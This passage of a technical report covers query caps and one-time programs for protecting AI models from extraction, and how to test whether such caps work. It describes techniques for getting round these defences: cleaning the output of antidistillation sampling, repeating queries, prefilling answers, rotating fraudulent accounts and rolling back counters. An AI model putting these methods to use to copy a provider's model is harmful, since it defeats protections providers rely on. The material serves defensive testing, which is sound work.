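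The safest order is to approve the new version, update the machines, and then withdraw the old version. If 2% of 1,000 machines fail to update, those 20 machines will lose the model when their leases run out. The provider could wait for them, but any customer could then keep the flawed version usable by claiming that an update had failed.

NVIDIA also advises operators to keep the approved values for the previous version so that they can return to it. This is sensible for an ordinary update. After a security fix, the operator can keep those values on file but should take them off the active list, or the key server will go on accepting the flawed version. Once a chip has burned a fuse for new firmware, its owner cannot go back to the old version. If the new firmware is faulty, the owner has to wait for another release, so it is better to try the firmware on a few machines before burning fuses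 in the rest.

Researchers sometimes need an old version to repeat an experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the last-layer attack on ada and babbage, because the company has retired both models. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models interrupts comparative studies. It has promised to preserve its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again.

For a model on a customer's machine, the provider could make an exception by approving the old software on one named computer for a few days. The provider should give that computer a key that decrypts only the old model, so that someone who exploits the old software's known flaw cannot access the current model.

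## Programs that can be run only a fixed number of times

An enclave that limits queries has to hide an entire running program and keep a count that nobody can reset. A *one-time program* works on only one input, which the holder chooses. It is meant to limit use with much simpler protected parts and no further contact with the owner.

In *One-Time Programs*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) define a one-time program as one that computes a secret function f but lets its holder learn only f(x) for one input x and roughly how much computation f takes. A *k-time program* allows k inputs.

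The holder can still repeat the same input, because that reveals nothing new. Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes one-time programs useless for protecting a film, since someone who has decrypted it once can watch it forever. They work better for a program that plays the board game Go. The holder can replay the same moves, but the program stops responding as soon as a move changes.

Ordinary software can't limit how many times it is run, because the holder can copy the program before using it, or save the state of a virtual machine and restore it afterwards. Each copy will behave as if it were running for the first time. Encrypting or disguising the code doesn't help, because the holder can copy the disguised version too. Every construction therefore needs something the holder cannot copy or reset.

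### Garbled circuits and one-time memories

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a *garbled circuit*, an encrypted version of a program that works on only one input at a time. The owner rewrites the program as a network of simple logic gates and gives every input bit two random keys, called *labels*, one for 0 and one for 1.

Suppose the program checks a two-bit PIN and the correct PIN is 10. The labels are A₀ and A₁ for the first bit, and B₀ and B₁ for the second. The owner encrypts the answer to each possible PIN with the matching pair of labels:

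| PIN | Labels needed to decrypt the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | A₀ and B₀ | Refuse |
| 01 | A₀ and B₁ | Refuse |
| 10 | A₁ and B₀ | Open |
| 11 | A₁ and B₁ | Refuse |

The owner shuffles the four encrypted answers and sends them to the holder. A holder with the labels A₁ and B₀ can decrypt only one of them. In a larger program, most gates contain labels for the next gate instead of answers, so the holder works through the circuit one gate at a time.

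The holder must get exactly one label for each bit. Anyone who also had B₁ could test 11 as well as 10, and anyone with all four labels could test every PIN. The owner puts each pair of labels in a *one-time memory*, a small device that releases whichever label the holder chooses and then releases nothing more. The two-bit program needs two of these devices.

A one-time memory sets a single bit to record its use, then reads out the chosen label and never accesses the other one. Its security therefore depends on the assumptions that nobody can reset that bit and that nobody can read a label the device has never accessed. Because the device does no computing, it gives an attacker far less to measure than a processor that ran the whole program would.

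The holder could try to gain an advantage by reading one memory, studying the circuit and only then choosing the next bit. Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove the simple version secure against this. They added a random bit to each memory, and the device releases that bit with whichever label the holder reads. The circuit's output stays scrambled until the holder combines all these bits, so the holder must choose the whole input before learning anything about the answer.

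### Allowing more uses

To allow k uses, the owner can supply k separate garbled circuits, each with new labels and its own memories. With 16-byte labels and a standard method that takes 32 bytes for each AND gate and nothing for XOR gates, the storage needed is about

32 × k × (g + n) bytes

where g is the number of AND gates and n the number of input bits. For a program with a million AND gates and a 256-bit input, this comes to:

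| Uses | Garbled circuits | One-time memories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 megabytes | 256 |
| 1,000 | 32 gigabytes | 256,000 |
| 1 million | 32 terabytes | 256 million |

A hardware counter needs only 20 bits to count to a million. The circuits are also large because each must contain every step the program might take, even if most inputs need only a few. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a much smaller program with equally simple hardware would have let two parties compute on their private data without exchanging more data for longer computations, which was then a central open problem. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, achieved this a year later, but it is very slow.

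### A one-time program on a $500 computer

Zhao and colleagues built one-time programs with Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), which stops all other software while a protected program runs. They estimated that a suitable computer would cost less than $500 in 2018. They tried two designs:

- In the direct design, TXT runs the whole program. It checks a flag in the computer's TPM chip, changes the flag and then processes the customer's data.
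- In the garbled design, TXT only hands out one label for each input bit. The customer then evaluates the garbled circuit on an ordinary processor.

Their main example was a genetic test for breast cancer risk. The company wanted to hide which 22 genetic variants it checked and how it scored them, while the customer wanted to keep a file of 701,478 variants private. The table shows the customer's waiting time in this test and two others:

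| Company's secret data | Customer's data | Direct design | Garbled design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 bits | 22.4 million bits (the genetic test) | 33 seconds | 57 minutes |
| 880 bits | 224,000 bits | 9 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 88,000 bits | 224,000 bits | 15 minutes | 35 seconds |

The garbled version of the genetic test was about 100 times slower, even though the team had to evaluate its circuit on a 40-core server because their main computer ran out of memory. It was faster only when the company had a lot of secret data. Much of that advantage arose because the direct design used the TPM to lock and unlock each piece of data, which took around half a second each time. Zhao and colleagues note that the direct design could instead encrypt all the data with one key and have the TPM protect only that key. That would probably remove most of the difference.

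Both designs assume that the customer might copy the hard drive or tap the motherboard but won't take the chips apart. They also limit each computer rather than each customer, so someone who buys five computers can run the test on five people.

### Building one-time memories from phones

The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in his blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022) that he knew of nobody who had built one-time memories for real use. In *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (2022), Eldridge, Goel, Green and colleagues looked for a substitute in hardware that people already own, and used the guess counters that protect keys on phones and in cloud backups. They call this mechanism a *counter lockbox*. It releases a key for the right password and deletes the key after too many wrong guesses.

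To imitate a one-time memory, the owner sets up two lockboxes that each allow one password guess. One contains the label for 0 and has the password "0", and the other contains the label for 1 and has the password "1". The owner shuffles them. An honest holder who wants the label for 0 tries "0" on both. The box with that password opens, and the other deletes its label.

A cheat can try "0" on one lockbox and, if it opens, "1" on the other. This yields both labels half the time. To make cheating harder, the owner splits each label into ℓ pieces and puts each piece in its own lockbox. The cheat must now guess which ℓ of the 2ℓ lockboxes have the password "0", without making any mistakes. The chance of success is

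(ℓ! × ℓ!) / (2ℓ)!

which is 1 in 6 for ℓ = 2 and about 1 in 10²³ for ℓ = 40. But with ℓ = 40, every input bit takes 80 lockboxes.

Eldridge and colleagues reduced the number by using an error-correcting code, which lets the program stay secure even if a cheat gets both labels in a limited number of places. They aimed for a chance of cheating below 1 in 2⁵⁰:

| Input | Lockboxes for one run | Lockboxes per input bit |
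|---|---|---|
| 192 bits | 7,224 | 38 |
| 256 bits | 10,528 | 41 |
| 5,000 bits | 113,440 | 23 |
| 300,000 bits | 5.9 million | 20 |

By the formula above, the simple method would need about 11,900 lockboxes for a 192-bit input at the same security level, so the code needs around 40% fewer.

A $300 iPad appeared to support about 1,024 lockboxes, at about 30 cents each. Outside developers could use them only by removing Apple's software restrictions. One run with a 256-bit input would take 11 iPads, and a program with 1,000 uses would take more than 10,000, costing about $3 million. Cloud lockboxes can be free, but Apple and Google allow only one per account, so the owner would have to open thousands of accounts.

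Eldridge and colleagues suggest small inputs such as passwords and compressed fingerprints. They also warn that criminals could use the method for ransomware that releases a victim's files only when given proof of payment, with no server for the police to shut down. Companies that let apps create lockboxes might therefore want to limit how many each app can have.

### Parts that wear out

Deng and colleagues proposed in 2017 that hardware could limit its own use by wearing out. Reading a key would require passing a signal through microscopic switches that break after repeated use. An attacker could not restore the hardware to an earlier state from a backup, because the switches would be physically damaged.

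Switches don't all last equally long. Suppose each one breaks after somewhere between 51 and 150 uses, with every number equally likely. A single switch would be a poor limit, since some customers would get almost three times as many uses as others. The owner can instead split the key among 1,000 switches so that any 500 pieces are enough to rebuild it. The key then becomes unreadable when the 501st switch breaks, which almost always happens between 95 and 105 uses.

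This calculation assumes that the switches fail independently. If a whole batch were more durable than expected, all the limits would be too high. Wear limits only how often someone can read the key from the switches. Someone who can save the key after the first reading doesn't need the switches again, so the key has to stay inside protected hardware or unlock something that can be used only once.

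*One Time Programs with Limited Memory* (Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2015) uses no special memory devices. Its construction assumes instead that the device has limited memory and can leak only a limited amount of data.

### Counting signatures on a blockchain

A public record can also stop people from using something twice. Krenn and Lorünser (2021), in *Single-Use Delegatable Signatures Based on Smart Contracts*, let someone authorise another person to sign a limited number of documents:

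1. The owner publishes a smart contract tied to a secret number and gives that number to the delegate.
2. To sign, the delegate sends the contract a hash of the document and a zero-knowledge proof of knowing the number.
3. The contract checks the proof, stores the hash and rejects later requests.
4. Anyone who receives the document checks that its hash matches the one in the contract.

The proof is tied to the document, so a computer on the network can't intercept the request and substitute a different hash. To allow n signatures, the contract stores up to n hashes and then stops. Setting up the basic contract cost a little over $1, and each signature about 26 cents, at the price of Ethereum when Krenn and Lorünser wrote.

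The holder can copy the secret number but gains no extra uses, because the count is on the blockchain. The scheme therefore relies on an honest majority keeping the blockchain's records intact, and on recipients checking them. Krenn and Lorünser left the formal security proofs to future work.

This method cannot protect a model's weights, because anyone can read the data in a public contract. A contract could record that a customer has paid for 1,000 queries, but the computer that runs the model would still have to enforce that limit. Other researchers have designed general one-time programs based on blockchains, but Eldridge and colleagues note that these depend on very strong cryptographic tools.

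### Why quantum programs can still be reused

Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012) proved in *Quantum one-time programs* that quantum states alone cannot turn ordinary *deterministic* functions, which always give the same output for the same input, into one-time programs. This limit holds even though quantum states seem ideal for such programs, since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring one usually changes it.

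The attack relies on quantum computations being reversible. The holder runs the program on an input and reads the output. Because the output was certain in advance, reading it barely disturbs the state. The holder then runs the computation backwards to recover the original program and tries another input.

The only exceptions are functions that the holder can learn completely from a single answer. For example, if a program adds a secret number a to the holder's number b, the holder can learn a by entering b = 0, so a one-time program can just reveal a. Broadbent and colleagues also showed that one-time programs are possible, even for quantum computations, if the owner supplies one-time memories.

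Broadbent, Gharibian and Zhou (2018), in *Towards Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware*, designed a one-time memory, which lets its holder read only one of two secrets. It uses a device that keeps no record of past requests, so there is no record to roll back. The owner sends the device along with n *qubits*, the quantum equivalent of bits. The holder measures all the qubits in one way to get the password for the first secret, or in another way to get the password for the second. Either measurement destroys the information needed for the other password.

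The proof covers only a limited number of requests. The chance of getting both secrets with m requests is at most about

2^(2m − 0.228n)

With 1,000 qubits, the bound is useful only up to about 113 requests. Because the device doesn't count, it can't stop the holder from making more. Broadbent and colleagues believe the scheme is secure for many more requests but could not prove it. The device must also reject quantum inputs, or the holder could use the same kind of reversal as before.

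### Random outputs and language models

The reversal attack can fail when a program's output is random. If there are a million equally likely outputs, reading one changes the state, so the holder can't both keep that output and restore the original program.

*Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) uses this to design one-time tokens for any randomised program, including generative AI models. The size of the quantum token doesn't depend on the size of the program, which can run on an ordinary computer. The security proof requires outputs with high *min-entropy*, meaning that even the most likely output must be improbable. If that output has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, the min-entropy is 20 bits.

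A language model can meet this condition when it writes a story, but not when it answers "yes" or "no". Even long answers may not be safe. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* that an attacker can repeatedly extract any part of the output that is certain, even if the rest is random. A model might explain a maths problem differently every time but always reach the same solution. The attacker could then collect solutions to many problems from one token, and correct solutions are among the most useful data for training a copy.

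The proof also assumes the protected program is a perfect black box, which the holder can run but not inspect. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) shows that if a standard problem in lattice cryptography is hard, there are functions with highly unpredictable outputs that no one-time program can protect once the attacker can examine its code. Some functions with partly predictable outputs are impossible to protect even if the program is a perfect black box.

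Gupte and colleagues proved that no general method can leak as little as possible for every function, under a common assumption about which problems are hard for quantum computers. They did find a method that is the best possible among programs whose holders can test whether the quantum state is intact, but it too needs an idealised black box.

*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) contains the proposal closest to a query cap for AI. Its motivating example is access to a powerful AI model. The programs can keep earlier queries in memory, as a chatbot does, and the holder cannot return to an earlier point in the conversation or split it into two.

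The quantum token in this design grows with the number of uses k in proportion to some power of log k. If that power were 2, going from a thousand uses to a million would make the token four times as large, whereas k garbled circuits would take 1,000 times as much space. A version of the scheme lets a company with no quantum equipment issue the programs, but the customer still needs a quantum computer. The security proof again assumes a black box. Program obfuscation could replace the black box, but nobody has proved that the result would be secure.

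### How far this is from a large language model

A garbled language model would need no quantum computer, so its cost is easier to estimate. Take a model with 8 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, which makes an 8-gigabyte file. For each token it reads or writes, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Together these take at least 100 AND gates, so the garbled circuit for one token needs

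8 billion × 100 × 32 bytes ≈ 26 terabytes

A conversation with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer would require about 26 petabytes of data, and 1,000 such conversations would require about 26 exabytes. The customer would have to download or collect all of it in advance. At 1 gigabit per second, downloading the data for a single token would take 57 hours.

The one-time memories are a smaller problem. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token in the prompt takes 15 bits, so a 500-token prompt needs 7,500 memories.

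Evaluating the circuit would also be slow. The circuit for Zhao and colleagues' genetic test was about 11 gigabytes and took 52 minutes to evaluate. At that speed, the language model would take about 84 days per token. This estimate is rough because the two sizes measure slightly different things and the prototype dates from 2019, but even a system 1,000 times faster would take two hours per token.

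Better methods, such as using weights with fewer bits, could shrink the circuit, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave 256 gigabytes per token, 32 times the size of the original weight file. By contrast, a well-configured GPU with a TEE runs language models only a few per cent slower than usual. An enclave with a protected counter is therefore the only practical choice at present for a model on a customer's machine, although the provider has to trust extra hardware.

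### What k answers reveal

Garbled circuits are practical for much smaller models. A logistic regression with 100 inputs of 8 bits each takes about 100 multiplications and additions, so its circuit needs roughly 320 kilobytes per use, plus a little for converting the total into a probability. A lender could store the circuits for 1,000 uses on a memory stick, but would also have to supply 800,000 one-time memories.

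But small models are also the easiest to copy from their answers. Even a perfect k-time program guarantees only that the holder learns no more than what k answers reveal. If this program returns exact probabilities, 101 well-chosen answers reveal all its parameters. A program with 1,000 uses would therefore let its holder copy the model without breaking the cryptography.

The lender could sell programs with only 50 uses each. One buyer would have 50 equations for 101 unknowns, which is too few to solve for the parameters. Three buyers who shared their answers would have up to 150 equations, which could be enough.

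## Testing whether a limit does its job

Testers have to check both whether the counter enforces the limit and whether the limit prevents the harm. For example, even if each of the lender's programs stopped after 50 uses, an attacker would still get what they wanted if enough buyers shared their answers.

### Does the counter enforce its number?

A tester can start with an account limited to, say, 100 queries and record every answer that arrives. The provider's own usage report isn't enough, because a counter that misses a query will leave it out of the report too. Five tests cover the most likely faults:

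| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | Uses 99 queries, then sends 50 requests at once | One answer and 49 refusals |
| Crash | Stops the server after it counts a query but before it sends the answer | No answer, and one query fewer remaining |
| Old state | Saves the system's state with 100 queries left, uses them all, then restores the saved state | No more answers |
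| Lost counter | Cuts the connection between the servers and the counter, then keeps sending requests | Refusals, or no more answers than the planned emergency allowance |
| Other routes | Uses all 100 queries, then tries every other way to reach the same model | Refusals everywhere |

Timing faults may appear only occasionally, so the tester should repeat the simultaneous requests many times and spread them over several servers. If the system gives an extra answer in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. With a limit on tokens or money, some overrun may be unavoidable, and the tester should compare it with the maximum overrun the provider has calculated.

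The tester should also stop the server at other moments. The customer may lose a query in a crash, or a whole block if the system reserves queries in blocks, but the system should never return an answer without counting it. If the system allows a retry that doesn't count as a new query, the tester should check that repeated crashes don't give the customer several different answers for one counted query.

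Restoring an old state tests whether the count can be rolled back. The tester should also start two copies of the program from the same saved state and confirm that together they give no more than 100 answers. Providers need to run the rollback test on their own servers too, because an administrator who restores last night's database could erase a day's use from every customer's count.

When the counter service recovers from a failure, it should add to its count the queries that the servers answered while it was down. Otherwise, an attacker who can overload the counter gets a new emergency allowance each time.

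The search for other routes to the model should include batch jobs, other API keys, the provider's chat website and older versions of the model. It should also cover the cloud platforms and third-party aggregators that Chinese companies allegedly used, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). If the direct API, the batch service and two cloud platforms each allow 100 queries, the real limit is 400. A provider may accept that, but it must then use 400 when judging whether the limit prevents copying.

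A counter can also be too strict. A customer who sends one query at a time, with no crashes, should receive all 100 answers.

In July 2026, the US nonprofit MITRE added a general procedure for simulated attacks to *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Under the procedure, testers should set success criteria and stopping conditions in advance, and run destructive tests in an isolated environment. Someone should then take responsibility for each fault, fix it and test again. MITRE also suggests turning confirmed failures into tests that the company can rerun after later changes. That would suit usage limits well, since every new product or reseller can add a way to bypass the counter.

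### Describing the attacker

A counter that passes all five tests may still enforce the wrong limit. Whether 100,000 queries are too many depends on who is sending them and what they receive. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich describe an attacker by the query budget, Q (total calls), the data budget, D (distinct prompts), and an *interface profile*, P. The profile covers what the attacker can send (such as the first words of the model's answer), what the provider does to each answer before returning it, and what comes back (such as token probabilities).

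Libon and colleagues don't count anything the attacker does on their own computers, because the provider can't limit it. A usage cap affects only Q.

In most tests of defences that alter answers, researchers have assumed that Q equals D. Their attacker sends each prompt once and trains on whatever answer comes back. Research on attacks has a similar weakness. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few explicitly defined the attacker's knowledge, abilities and goals, and that some of those definitions didn't match the experiments.

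### How the attacker changes the verdict

Libon and colleagues showed how much these assumptions matter by retesting *antidistillation sampling* (ADS), one of the methods of altering answers that Liu and colleagues also tried. ADS uses a small model as a stand-in for the attacker's student. For each possible next token, it estimates how much training on that token would harm the student. It then chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to

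exp(log p / τ + λ × Δ)

Here p is the model's probability for the token, τ is the usual randomness setting, Δ is the estimated harm and λ is the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the model chooses tokens as usual. A higher λ spoils the training data more but also makes answers worse for honest customers.

A model with 7 billion parameters answered 5,231 prompts from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and a student model with 3 billion parameters trained on the answers. The main results cover five strengths of ADS that left the larger model at least 70% accurate, a loss of at most 20 percentage points.

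ADS's designers first tested it against an attacker who sent each prompt once and trained a student model on the raw answers. At the strongest setting, the student's accuracy fell by about 40%, and it did worse than if it had never seen the answers, so the defence seemed to make copying pointless.

But much of the damage was easy to remove. One answer contained a correct calculation of how many minutes a man spent on his dog each day, followed by line after line of "xD". Libon and colleagues wrote a simple program to delete repeated characters, lines and phrases. After this cleanup, which needed no extra queries, the student now outperformed its untrained version at all five strengths.

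Next they let the attacker repeat a query up to twice when an answer was wrong. This made little difference while the total number of queries stayed at 5,231, because each repeat used up a query that could have gone to a new prompt. With twice as many queries, at the three weakest settings, the student almost matched one trained on unaltered answers.

An honest customer also has to ask again when ADS spoils an answer. The team therefore calculated a *matched-utility budget*, the number of queries an honest customer would need to get correct answers to the same prompts:

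Q = D × average number of attempts per correct answer

If the average were 1.8 attempts, for example, the budget would be about 9,400 queries. At the stronger settings, a budget of this kind was enough for the student to recover almost completely, though the team estimated these scores from the budgets it had tested instead of running each one. A provider can't cap the attacker below this level without also refusing an honest customer who has as many questions.

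Finally, the team changed the interface so that every answer began with the word "First". This raised the student's accuracy by about another 5 percentage points. After an ordinary opening, the model's next words are more predictable, so ADS changes fewer of them. DeepSeek's API lets customers write the start of an answer, a feature Anthropic removed starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

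| What the attacker does | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the raw answers | 5,231 | At the stronger settings, the student does worse than before training |
| Deletes repetition | 5,231 | The student improves on its starting accuracy at all five settings |
| Also repeats prompts that got wrong answers | At least 10,462 | Almost full recovery at the three weakest settings |
| Also starts each answer with "First" | Up to 20,924 | Almost full recovery at all five settings |

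The attacker in these tests knew which prompts to repeat because GSM8K comes with correct answers. A real attacker might not have that advantage. Someone collecting legal advice or essays, for example, would need another way to recognise bad answers. Extra queries stopped helping at the highest strength the team tried, which was well outside the main range, but at that strength the larger model was so inaccurate that few customers would want it.

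### What a claim about a cap has to include

A provider that uses ADS and has seen only the original test might wrongly conclude that a cap of 5,231 queries makes extraction impractical. An attacker could make extraction practical by deleting the repetition, or get further still by opening a second account.

A claim that a cap makes extraction impractical should therefore state Q, D and P, and how good a copy must be to cause harm. Libon and colleagues recommend basing the budgets on what an attacker could afford compared with their next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. They also recommend testing several budgets on the interface customers will use, and retesting whenever it changes.

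One good copy made within the budget disproves the claim that the limit prevents copying. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the testers may only have used a poor method. NIST similarly warns that evaluations in general can miss weaknesses that someone with more time, resources or luck would find.

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a company sells access to a model that answers tax questions, and says its cap of 2,000 queries per account per month makes copying the model impractical. The figures in this example are invented.

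The company first has to make its claim precise. Its model correctly answers 90% of a secret set of 2,000 test questions, and the company believes customers would start switching to a copy that scored 80%. An attacker could start with a free model that scores 60% and pay accountants $10,000 to write enough training examples to raise it to 80%. Copying the company's model makes sense only if it costs less than that. The company therefore claims that nobody can use its model's answers to reach 80% within six months for $10,000.

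Next comes the attacker's budget. A fraudulent account costs $150 to open, and the company bans it after a month. Each query costs 5 cents, so using the full 2,000 costs another $100. At $250 per account, the attacker can afford 40 accounts:

Q = 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 queries

The attacker has 20,000 different tax questions, so D is 20,000 and the attacker can send each question to the model four times. The interface returns only text and doesn't let customers write the beginning of the model's answer.

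The testers then carry out the attack, clean the answers and train a copy at each of several budgets:

| Accounts | Queries | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 66% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 75% |
| 40 | 80,000 | 82% |

With 2,000 test questions, the margin of error on the last score is about 1.7 percentage points, so the copy has passed 80% and the claim is false. If the company had tested only one account, it would have seen a score of 66% and concluded that the cap worked.

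The company considers two changes. It could lower the cap to 500 queries, or it could check identities more carefully, so that a fraudulent account costs $600. The testers work out the new budgets and repeat the attack. The company also counts how many of its 10,000 honest customers would exceed each cap:

| Cap per month | Cost of opening an account | Accounts for $10,000 | Queries | Copy's score | Honest customers refused |
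|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $150 | 40 | 80,000 | 82% | 1.5% |
| 500 | $150 | 57 | 28,500 | 77% | 9% |
| 2,000 | $600 | 14 | 28,000 | 77% | 1.5% |

Both changes keep the copy below 80%, but the lower cap refuses 900 honest customers a month instead of 150. Stricter identity checks look better, although the company should also count the newcomers who fail them or give up.

The result depends on the company banning fraudulent accounts within a month. If it never noticed them, each $600 account could make 12,000 queries in six months for another $600. The attacker could then afford eight accounts and 96,000 queries, more than the 80,000 that produced the successful copy. The company should also test how long it takes to ban fraudulent accounts.

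The company can say from these figures that the best copy its testers could make for $10,000 scored 77%, given a cap of 2,000, text-only answers, $600 accounts and bans within a month. The figures don't show that copying is impractical for someone with $50,000, a better collection of questions or a better way to train the copy.

### What published guidance recommends

Four widely used sources of security guidance recommend query limits, but none gives a number or a specific test of whether a limit works:

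| Source | Recommended limit | Purpose of the limit | Closest thing to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Short-term limits on rate, bursts and simultaneous requests, plus longer-term quotas | Slowing extraction and other attacks, and preventing overload | General procedure for simulated attacks |
| OWASP | Rate limits and quotas for each source of requests | Preventing overload, runaway costs and copying | Monitoring for unusual use |
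| NIST | Limits on users' queries | Making extraction and harmful prompting harder | General evaluations of a model's weaknesses |
| RAND | Limits on requests from each source in a set period | Preventing overload | Regular security assessments |

MITRE's advice, revised in July 2026, is the most detailed. MITRE suggests applying limits by user, API key, customer organisation, device or other verified identity, and watching for people who rotate accounts or use stolen credentials. It also warns that limits may not stop attacks that need few requests. In a separate entry, it recommends capping the work that one request can start, including an agent's retries, tool calls and spending.

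*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025), from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, recommends limiting requests from "a single source entity". It doesn't specify whether an entity is an account, a person or a company. In the tax example, that choice makes the difference between 2,000 and 80,000 queries. OWASP also recommends restricting log-probabilities and logit bias, which the last-layer attack uses.

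NIST is the most sceptical. It says determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits, and that companies should use such limits with caution. It also notes that restricting the total number of queries may prevent some beneficial uses.

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) names query limits as a safeguard in its description of model extraction. But its table of controls lists them only as protection against overload and excessive use of resources, and recommends regular security assessments, among other measures, against model theft. A company that followed the table alone might set its cap by how much traffic its servers can handle, which has little to do with how many answers an attacker needs to copy the model.

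General guidance can reasonably omit a specific cap, because the right one depends on the model, the interface and the attacker. The lack of a test is harder to justify, since the five enforcement tests would suit almost any counter. NIST is preparing more detailed security controls for AI systems, which could include such tests.
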